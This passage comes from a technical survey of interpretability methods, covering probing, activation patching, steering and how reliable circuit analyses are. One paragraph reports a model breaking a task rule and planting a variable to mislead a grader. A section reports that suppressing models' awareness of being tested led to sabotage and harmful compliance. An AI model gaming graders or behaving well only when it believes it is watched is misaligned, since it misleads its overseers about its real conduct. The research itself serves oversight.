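A circuit that includes only components with a measurable effect on the output can also omit the steps by which the model builds a feature. For example, Pythia 70M has a feature that helps it continue numbered lists. The original circuit for predicting "4" after items numbered 1, 2 and 3 included this feature and a mechanism that copies from earlier in the list, but none of the steps that produce the feature.

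Besides the chain of number detectors, Mueller found a parallel chain leading to the feature. This chain started with features for commas in general, continued with features for commas in lists of numbers, and ended with features for both the commas and the items in such lists. The feature that both chains lead to also turned out to respond mainly to numbers, not to all ordered sequences.

The same search found features for numbered citations, which may reflect the many citations in the sample text more than how the model continues a list. Mueller labelled the features by hand and studied only one case in a very small model, so the result illustrates the problem but does not measure how much circuits usually miss. It also shows that including every local cause would soon make the graph too large to understand. Mueller suggests keeping some of these causes and using more varied text, with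 separate test data to find those that matter beyond the original sample.

### The cost of testing combinations

The obvious remedy for redundancy is to remove components in combination, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads:

| Heads removed together | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| One | 144 |
| Two | 10,296 |
| Three | 487,344 |
| Any number | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

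Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they checked whether their circuit was complete. A complete circuit should respond like the full model when an experimenter removes the same heads from both. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tried only a few. Removing random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, revealed no serious mismatch, which made the circuit look much more complete than it was. They then used a greedy search, which built each subset one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. It found subsets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original preference for the right name.

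Mueller also suggests greedy search as a compromise, but it can fail in a case as simple as Either. Removing *t* or *h* alone has no effect, so there is no basis for picking either one first.

Gong and colleagues reduce the cost by starting from components already known to matter. They remove this primary set *P* and measure how much the effect of removing each other component *u* has grown:

$$\mathrm{growth}(u)=\mathrm{effect}(u\mid P\ \text{removed})-\mathrm{effect}(u\mid P\ \text{present}).$$

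Testing the other 141 heads takes 284 runs per prompt when the three name movers are the primary set. The test ranked a randomly chosen backup name mover above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so about 67% of the time.

Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail completely. In Backup, *h* has an activation of 1, but removing it or changing it slightly doesn't affect the output. The same is true of the weekend unit in the coat network, which can never affect the output. A score based only on these measurements therefore can't distinguish an idle backup from an irrelevant unit.

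Their method also has limits. The growth for *h* is 1 in both Either and Backup, so growth can reveal redundancy but not which kind it is. The method also needs a primary set to start from. Mueller says simple removal would find the first cause in a case of preemption, but in Backup the compensation is complete and hides that cause. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by using path patching to measure their direct effect on the output. Evidence from other circuits is positive but weaker. In tests of four types of mechanism, growth agreed with the measured compensation in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

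A frozen-path test takes one extra run if the researcher knows what to hold fixed. Otherwise, it also requires a search, because Halpern's definition allows any set of other variables to be held fixed. Holding every other component fixed takes little compute, but it measures only direct effects. The duplicate-token heads would then seem irrelevant, because they write their information at the second "John" and other heads carry it to the end of the sentence.

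Freezing can also put the network into a state that no input would produce. In Backup, only an intervention can make *b* 0 when *t* is 0 and *h* is 1. Rushing and Nanda warn that models may behave erratically in such states, and suggest either holding the normalisation factors fixed or avoiding zero ablation. When Gong and colleagues held these factors fixed, backups ranked above other heads 98% of the time, up from 94%, mainly because they measured less growth in unrelated heads.

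## When readable information is not used

Removal tests can fail to detect a representation that helped cause an output. Researchers also make the opposite mistake and credit an output to a representation that played no part in it. Sometimes they do this because the representation was easy to read, and sometimes because the test itself gave the representation an effect it did not have in the normal run.

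### What a probe learns

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the tense of a sentence. She collects sentences labelled "past" or "present", runs the model on each, and stores the activation pattern *h* from one layer. A simple probe then computes

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where *p* is the estimated probability that the sentence is in the past tense. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* fits the labels, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher reports the probe's accuracy on sentences that she kept out of the training.

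High accuracy shows only that information about tense is readable, not that the model uses it, because the procedure doesn't involve the model's output. The coat network likewise has a readable weekend unit that it doesn't use.

*Pareto Probing* (2020) warns that a very complex probe may have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. One check is selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang define as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control version with arbitrary labels. A probe that scores 95% with the real labels and 90% with arbitrary ones can fit almost anything, so its high score is weak evidence about the model. But even a highly selective probe may read information that the model doesn't use.

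*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a linguistic property (tense, subject number or object number) with models trained on tasks that did not. Pretrained word representations might have supplied the information, so in one comparison the models learned their word representations from scratch. Probes still read the properties about equally well whether or not the task required them.

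Newer tools translate activations into sentences, but they also don't show whether the information affects the output. Anthropic used one on Claude Mythos Preview, which had been told to complete a task without macros. The model used macros anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", to its script. The translated activations described a trick to mislead a grader, though the model never mentioned this in its text. Anthropic did not test whether this awareness of a grader affected what the model wrote.

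### Removing what the probe found

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing the information and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. One way to do this is to subtract the part of the activation pattern that lies along the probe's direction:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

The researcher then trains a new probe on what is left and repeats the process until no linear probe does better than chance. The study applied this approach to the language model BERT, for example by erasing part-of-speech information and measuring how BERT's word predictions changed. It found that high probe accuracy did not mean that the model used the information for its predictions.

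In a more recent example, two dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B seemed to hold the carried 1 in addition problems, but deleting them left almost all of the model's sums correct.

Removal can also make unused information look important. Suppose it snows every weekend and never on weekdays in the coat network's training data. A probe for weekends might then learn the direction (0, 1, 1), which combines the snow unit with the weekend unit. Removing this direction on a snowy weekend changes the hidden activations from (0, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 0). The answer changes from "coat" to "no coat" because the removal also erases the snow information, even though the network doesn't use the weekend unit.

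When removal has no effect, the cause may be a backup component, or information that remains in a form the probes could not read.

### The Othello network

The best-known case in which intervention strengthened the evidence from probes is a network that plays Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a network on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The game has far too many possible sequences of moves for the network to memorize.

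According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the network has eight layers and learns to predict legal moves, not good ones. Probes could read the state of the board from its activations. But the original study used non-linear probes, which might have computed part of the board state themselves. Even if the network represented the board, its predictions might not have depended on that representation.

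An intervention can test this because its effect is predictable from the rules. After Black opens at C4, Black has discs on C4, D4, D5 and E4, White has one on E5, and it is White's turn.

| Disc represented on D5 | Legal moves for White |
|---|---|
| Black, as in the real game | C3, C5, E3 |
| White, after an intervention | B3, C3, D3, E3, F3 |

If the network uses its representation of D5, changing that representation from black to white should make the network stop predicting C5 and start predicting B3, D3 and F3. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce exactly this change. In the experiments Chalmers describes, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board.

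The later study also showed how a probe can miss information that a network uses. It found that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, and that linear probes can read this. Let *c* be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The network encodes the product *m* = *ct*. Across positions where each player is equally likely to be next, *m* may have no correlation with *c*, so a linear probe for "black" could miss this direction even though the network uses it for every move.

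### Harding's three conditions

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed the three conditions for a representation that *L*₃ met in Adder 1: information, use and possible misrepresentation. The Othello network's representation of D5 appears to meet them too:

- **Information:** A probe can read the colour of the disc on D5 from the activations.
- **Use:** Changing the representation should change the predicted moves in the way the rules require, as it did for the squares in the experiments.
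- **Misrepresentation:** After the intervention, the network represents a black disc as white. If it then plays B3, which is illegal on the real board, the false representation explains the mistake.

The misrepresentation in this example is artificial, like the one Geiger and colleagues produced in their network for comparing pairs. Better evidence would come from an ordinary game in which the probe read the wrong colour and the network made the corresponding illegal move.

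*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition. Harding includes it because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. The paper argues that neither explains anything alone. For example, a network that represents D5 correctly could still make an illegal move if its later layers processed the information badly. The paper also objects to making a general definition of representation depend on a particular task.

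Causal attribution must specify the input as well as the task. If C4 were empty in the position above, White's legal moves would still be C3, C5 and E3. The network may use its representation of C4 in many positions and still give the same answer without it here. It might not use the representation in this case, or it might use it as one of two sufficient reasons for ruling out C4, since the square is occupied and a white disc there would trap nothing.

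### How a patch can create an effect

Interventions have their own problem when they change only one direction in the activations. Consider a new coat network that recommends a coat only at weekends. The weekend input *W* has a direct connection to the output, and there are also two hidden units:

$$y=2W+0\cdot h_1+2h_2-1 .$$

The first hidden unit is 2 at weekends and 0 on weekdays, but its outgoing weight is 0. The second could affect the output, but it is 0 every day. The hidden units therefore contribute nothing to the decision, and *y* is 1 at weekends and −1 on weekdays.

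To patch along a direction *v* of length 1, a researcher replaces only the part of the activation pattern that lies along it. If *h* is the pattern in the current run and *h*′ the pattern in the other run, the result is

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h)\,v .$$

Suppose the patch acts along the diagonal direction *v* = (0.71, 0.71). The weekend pattern (2, 0) has a component of 1.41 along *v*, and the weekday pattern (0, 0) has a component of 0. The patch therefore adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), which is (1, 1).

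| What the researcher copies into the weekday run | Hidden units | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0 | −1 |
| Both units | 2, 0 | −1 |
| The first unit | 2, 0 | −1 |
| The second unit | 0, 0 | −1 |
| The diagonal direction | 1, 1 | 1 |

The last patch makes the weekday output exactly what it would be at a weekend. It does this by taking the difference between the days from a unit with no effect and using it to activate a unit that is normally silent. A researcher could easily but wrongly conclude that the hidden layer passes weekend information to the output along this diagonal. Much like this patch, the parasite features in Pythia and Llama combined two unconnected directions.

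### The dispute over illusions

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion. They call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. They found an example in GPT-2 Small.

In the circuit for the Mary and John task, the inhibition heads mainly signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work found that the perceptron in layer 8, which lies between these heads and the name movers, contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search to look for the position information in that perceptron. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A loss above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

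| What they patched | Preference lost | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole perceptron in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole perceptron slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect in the same test, so the method can also find genuine representations.

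Transformers have many directions that could produce such illusions. Each perceptron in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in every perceptron between two communicating components. They also show that such patches are roughly equivalent to small edits to the weights, like the one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. An edit can therefore change a model's answer even if the edited weights never stored the fact.

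Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a genuine representation can also have a disconnected part. A network's inputs make its activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason why all of these should affect later layers. They illustrate this with a small network from the original paper, which copies its input *x*:

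$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3 .$$

The third unit carries the signal, so patching its activation from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output to 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of this direction, the patch changed the output only to 1.8. The test for illusions would therefore classify even this genuine direction as illusory.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5. But the same happens with the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory in this network, so the test still does not distinguish the two. They note that the distinction is artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles.

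Wu and colleagues also think the result in GPT-2 Small is too weak to count as a discovery. The patch changed only 4.2% of answers, while their own work on another model often reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by noting that several components often contribute to the same behavior. If patching each one removed half the preference, patching three together would reliably change the answer.

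The objection to the word "illusion" is reasonable if the claim is only that a direction can control the output. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as facts about how networks work. For causal attribution, the comparison with the whole perceptron matters more than the choice of word. If replacing everything in a component with its value from the other sentence does not move the answer towards the other name, an effect from replacing one direction is poor evidence that the component carried the position information. The perceptron could still have carried it if it contains two representations of position whose effects cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible as a general explanation.

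### Steering and activations outside the usual range

In steering, researchers add a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding 1 to the second hidden unit in the new coat network makes it recommend a coat on a weekday, although that unit is 0 in every normal run. Steering shows that a feature can change an output. To show that it did so in a particular run, researchers also need evidence that the feature was active in that run and that its normal activity affected the output. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment could not provide this evidence because it pushed the feature far above its normal strength.

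*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention commonly push activations outside their natural distribution. This shift can be harmless if later layers ignore it, but it is a problem if it activates a hidden pathway that gives the expected answer, or if it changes the model's behaviour only in other situations.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. They set each pathway's threshold just above the highest value it received on any test prompt, so the pathways were inactive in normal runs but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to determine which successful interventions had depended on them.

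Distributed alignment search often found the planted pathways. When the model had to choose "he" or "she", pathways of the three more visible types supplied most of the preference in 81% to 100% of successful interventions, depending on the model and type. For subject-verb agreement, the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 Small to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Interventions can therefore have a high success rate even when they work through a mechanism that the model never normally uses.

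Checking whether the patched activations looked normal did not solve the problem. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than guessing, because patched activations tended to be closer to normal when a success used a planted pathway than when it was genuine.

Liu and Chen used a better test, which limited each neuron in later layers to the range it takes in normal runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the preference disappeared. When a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range, this drop was larger for a false success than for a genuine one at least 82% of the time. In the hardest cases, every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The test then succeeded only 39% to 70% of the time in the three larger models, compared with 50% for guessing.

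The results for unmodified models are more encouraging. With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range. The main exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that could not use the most important directions. About 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement looked suspicious. But the same measure detected at most 2.6% of false successes in the hardest planted cases, so the true rate of unusual combinations could be much higher than the measured rate.

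Researchers can also change the search to penalise directions that produce unusual activity in later layers. Liu and Chen did this in GPT-2 Small. On the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on the visible planted pathways from at least 98.5% to below 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not work when the search could not use the genuine direction, and most of the remaining successes were still false.

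### Suppressing the representation of being tested

Developers need to know whether a model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them. Detecting this recognition in the model's activations does not show that it affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

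Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to measure the effect by suppressing the representation. Researchers chose ten dictionary features related to fiction, simulations or suspicious content. They also made four directions by subtracting one prompt's activations from another's, using pairs such as a prompt about testing an AI and one about an ordinary conversation. They then pushed the model's activations away from each direction at every token.

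The main test used 100 scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave. Without intervention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested in over 80% of cases and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the chosen directions made it mention testing less often. Some of these interventions also made it misbehave, in up to 8% or 9% of cases. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of cases without any intervention.

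As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random dictionary features with equal strength. This reduced talk of testing by less and caused no misbehaviour, so the main result was not just an effect of disturbing the model. Dictionary features make a better control than random directions, which may barely overlap with anything the model uses. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own experiment, where removing a random subspace had almost no effect but also removed much less of the activations. Anthropic did not match the control's strength to that of the four directions made from prompts, so the control is less informative about them.

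The effect also depended on the test. Misbehaviour rose to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. In a later study by Anthropic, suppressing evaluation awareness in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview mainly made the model more willing to help people misuse it. Random control directions had smaller or statistically insignificant effects.

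Random controls cannot rule out that the chosen directions also encode good behaviour. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the features seemed to concern ethics, but says it cannot exclude the possibility. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also gives reason for caution, since it found that the effects of steering varied between models. Steering Qwen3 to be less aware that it was being tested doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks.

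Feng and colleagues studied evaluation awareness in the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They identified neurons whose activations differed when the model wrote that it was being tested, then fixed each one at its average value from the rest of the model's reasoning. This reduced both talk of testing and refusals of harmful requests. Refusals also fell on questions where the model never mentioned testing even without the intervention. On these questions, fixing 30,000 of the neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 54.5%.

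They then repeated the intervention without changing the activations along a direction known to produce refusal. If Δ is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output and *r* is the refusal direction, with length 1, the change they allowed was

$$\Delta_{\text{allowed}}=\Delta-(r\cdot\Delta)\,r .$$

This restored about half of the lost refusals, so roughly half the drop came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. The absence of written remarks about testing explained at most 4% to 10% of the drop. Unspoken awareness explained at most the remaining 39% to 47%, which also includes the effects of any other internal changes. These shares may not apply to Claude, but they show that suppressing awareness can change behaviour partly by suppressing something else.

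Anthropic also looked for an effect without intervening on the model. The researchers sampled ten responses to each of the 100 scenarios, using an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among responses that did not mention testing, the activations of four of the features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance, even when measured only on the prompt.

The experiments support Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests depended partly on representations related to being tested. They do not show that any one of these representations affected a particular response. The feature activations measured on a prompt were the same for all ten responses to it, so they cannot explain why the model misbehaved in one response and not in another.

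## How far the measurements can be trusted

Researchers can get a wrong answer even from a well-designed intervention if they estimate its effect badly. They often have to estimate because exact activation patching needs a separate run for each component on each prompt. Testing each of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects on a prompt at once, using gradients, which software already computes when training a network.

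### Replacing a curve with a straight line

Let *a* be a component's activation and *a* + δ the value that a researcher would patch in. *M*(*a*) is the output measure, such as a logit difference, with the rest of the input held fixed. Taylor's theorem splits the true effect of the patch into three parts:

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta+\Phi .$$

The gradient ∇*M* is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. The Hessian *H* is the rate at which the gradient changes, and Φ is the remainder. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term, ∇*M* · δ, so its error is ½δᵀ*H*δ + Φ. It treats the slope at *a* as constant all the way to *a* + δ.

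Suppose *M*(*a*) = *a*², the activation is 1, and the patch sets it to 0, so δ = −1. The output falls from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × (−1) = −2, twice the true effect. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order correction is ½ × (−1) × 2 × (−1) = 1. Adding it to −2 gives exactly −1, because *a*² has no terms above second order.

The estimate can also miss a cause completely. Let *M*(*a*) = min(1, *a*), so the output rises with the activation until it reaches 1, and let the activation be 3. Patching the activation to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the slope at 3 is 0, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 0. The second derivative is also 0, so the correction doesn't help. Exact patching would find this cause, though it would not find the redundant causes that removal tests miss.

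Measuring the slope at several points along the way gives a better estimate. With four steps, those points are 3, 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75. Only the last has a slope of 1, and each step changes the value by −0.75, so the estimate is −0.75. With 100 steps, it is −0.99.

### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared these estimates with exact patching in five families of language models, from GPT-2 Small to a Gemma model with nine billion weights. The models completed the Mary and John sentences, ranges of years, and factual statements.

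Zhang and Wang found that the error in the estimates comes mainly from the network downstream of the patched component, rather than from the component itself. In three families of models, the curvature of the final output was 2 to 66 times that of the function a neuron applies to its input, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than leaving them uncorrected.

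To find doubtful estimates without exact patching, they compute a reliability score,

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\,\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|} .$$

The score is the size of the missing second-order term relative to the estimate. For *M*(*a*) = *a*², it is 2/4 = 0.5, which matches the actual error of half the estimate. In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged were that far off. The score did much better without the quarter of components with the smallest effects. It is therefore a reasonable way to choose which estimates to check.

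The correction adds ½δᵀ*H*δ to the estimate. Researchers don't have to build the enormous matrix *H*, because a second backward pass gives *H*δ directly. This took just under three times as long as attribution patching. A slower version splits the patch into *K* equal steps and corrects each one, which divides the bound on the remaining error by *K*².

The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

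| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

In Pythia 410M, the patch was so large that a single step overshot and doubled the error. The factual task is more worrying because an error of about 41% remained even after five steps. Zhang and Wang report that the correction cut the median error for attention heads by 72% to 90%, but the median describes a typical head, not the few that matter most.

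The correction can change which heads a researcher includes in a circuit. In GPT-2 Small, one head that detects the repeated name has an effect of 0.77 under exact patching, the seventh largest of any head. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.17 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. The top 20 heads by attribution patching included 19 of the true top 20, and the corrected top 20 included all of them. On the year task, using five steps raised the share of the true top five that the method found from 70% to 83%.

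All these comparisons treat exact patching as the right answer, which is fair for predicting what happens when someone patches one component. But closer agreement with exact patching may not mean a better circuit. On the one circuit in the MIB benchmark that was known in advance, exact patching ranked connections much worse than attribution patching did. Zhang and Wang provide some more direct evidence by scoring circuits on how closely they reproduce the full model's behaviour. On this measure, the five-step correction beat attribution patching in five of six combinations of model and task.

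### Errors that do not average out

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that attribution patching's errors are systematic, so researchers can't count on removing most of them by averaging over many prompts. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign, and a component whose effect is overestimated on one prompt tends to be overestimated on similar prompts. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

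This regularity also makes the errors easier to correct. In Gemma 2 9B, a layer has up to 14,336 neurons, and Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of 256 of them exactly. Some were a representative sample, and the rest had the largest estimated effects. They then shifted every other estimate by the median error in the sample. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. Calculating the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine settings, so the sample has to be representative.

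Corrections learned from earlier prompts and applied to a component's average effect on new ones cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% on the Mary and John task in one Qwen model. Even a corrected average is no substitute for measuring what a component did on one prompt.

### Choices that change the verdict

An exact measurement can still mislead if it measures something other than what the researcher had in mind. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, had to choose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for rephrased and new questions.

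But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they took on other capital questions, the preference barely changed, even when the correct option was different. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question. The model evidently depends on this constant signal, and the neurons may encode something that all the questions share, such as their format. They do not explain why the model chose Paris over Stockholm. Comparing them with random neurons could not show this, because random neurons don't supply the constant signal.

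The choice of output measure matters in a similar way. Suppose a model has only three possible next words to choose from, and one component adds 2 to the logit of any name.

| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | "Mary" minus "John" | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the component | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Without it | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 26% |

The component has no effect on the logit difference between the two names, but it has a large effect on the probability of "Mary", and without it the model would write "the". Both results are correct. The component helps explain why the model wrote a name, but not why it wrote "Mary" rather than the other name.

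The choice of contrast input affects both what is measured and how accurate the measurement is. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching had a median error of 4.9% when Zhang and Wang took the replacement values from another prompt, and 13.2% when they used zeros. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) made contrast inputs by adding random noise to the encoded words, and found that different strengths of noise led to different circuits. The components that carry the effect of a slight disturbance may differ from those that carry the effect of a severe one.

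Connections' effects vary in size, so deciding which connections to include in a circuit also requires a threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving the threshold to the next value in the search made circuits two to three times larger or smaller.

### How much circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 Small exactly and found that a connection's effect varied widely between prompts for the same task. The standard deviation of the effect was often about half its average. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

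A connection can matter for one sentence and not for another, so variation in the exact effects isn't an error for someone who wants to explain a single answer. The extra variation from attribution patching is a problem because it comes from the estimate rather than the model.

They then searched for circuits on 100 random resamples of the same prompts. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one, so identical circuits score 1. The average score across three models and three tasks was 0.56 with resampled prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones. They tentatively suggest that a circuit should score at least 0.8 under resampling to be called stable. The resampled circuits also disagreed with the full model on 44% of examples on average, so many of them were poor explanations even before they were compared with each other.

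A method's settings can affect the result even more than the prompts do. On the year task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, two versions of one method found circuits with 10 and 28 connections, only three of which were in both. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither is clearly better by this test.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach the same conclusion, as a regulator would need them to. Mahale took options for seven settings from published software and tested 15,840 combinations on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small. Fewer than half of the combinations produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

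Mahale then reduced each circuit to a short statement of how many components the behaviour involved and whether it came mainly from early, middle or late layers. The statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in early layers, and the next most common was that it came from a few components, mainly in late layers. The output measure affected the statement more than any other setting, but even when two analysts used the same measure, their statements differed 59% of the time.

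The 73% figure exaggerates the disagreement about mechanism. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a small circuit naturally gets a different description from a large one. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, the layers still differed in 27% of pairs, against 38% for random circuits. A third of the circuits also had only 10 connections, and a careful analyst would reject these because they got only about half of the sentences right. Still, 27% is a high rate of disagreement about something as coarse as early or late layers, though it comes from one model and one task.

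### Several explanations that pass the same tests

More data could reduce some of this instability, but it would not help if several explanations fit perfectly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found such cases in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. When run alone, 85 of its possible circuits gave the right output every time. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of simple logical steps.

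The researchers also started from two algorithms and looked for each in the network. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network's units that passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each algorithm. Each variable in an algorithm had to correspond to particular units, so this was a stricter test than the one that flexible maps can always pass.

Two algorithms can fit a network equally well in tests but imply that it represents different things. For example, a network could compute "exclusive or" by working out whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, or by working out whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. If both algorithms fit equally well, the tests cannot establish whether the network represented "at least one" on the way to its answer.

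The count of 85 overstates the variety, since two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. But as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models are far larger and learn far more tasks, so these results do not show how many explanations to expect in them.

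*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. This is to be expected in a large network, which has so many possible combinations of connections that some have nearly the same total effect. Suppose four connections add 5, 4, 3 and 2 to the score of an answer, and the model gives the answer if the total exceeds 6. The connections that add 5 and 2 form one circuit that is enough to produce the answer, and those that add 4 and 3 form another.

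These two circuits share no connections, but they aren't really competing explanations. In the full network, all four connections contributed to the total of 14. We only have to choose between the circuits if we ask which small circuit could produce the answer alone, rather than what each connection added.

Something similar is true of another result from Yavuz, in which models answered two-step questions, such as finding the main character of *The Lion King* and then the villain. Replacing the values of 12 neurons with their values from the first step alone often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preference, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it. If replacing the values in either subset is enough to lose the answer, the answer depended on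 both.

### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuits can look different but work the same way. They gave five Pythia models sequences of unrelated words in which an earlier series began to repeat, and asked each model to predict the next word. Some sequences used rare words and others common ones. The 75 circuits they found differed with word frequency, which could suggest that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

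But connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most frequencies achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method did detect a real difference when tested on small networks trained to use separate components for two rules.

Researchers often test a circuit while keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the circuit leaves out. In one study, this raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

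Mahale replies that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same sentences, and that the circuits from GPT-2 Small did so hardly more often than chance. The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method with settings chosen to give accurate circuits, whereas Mahale varied the method and kept circuits that barely worked. Different connections are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms, but claiming that two circuits are equivalent requires testing them on the same inputs.

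### Whether there should be one explanation

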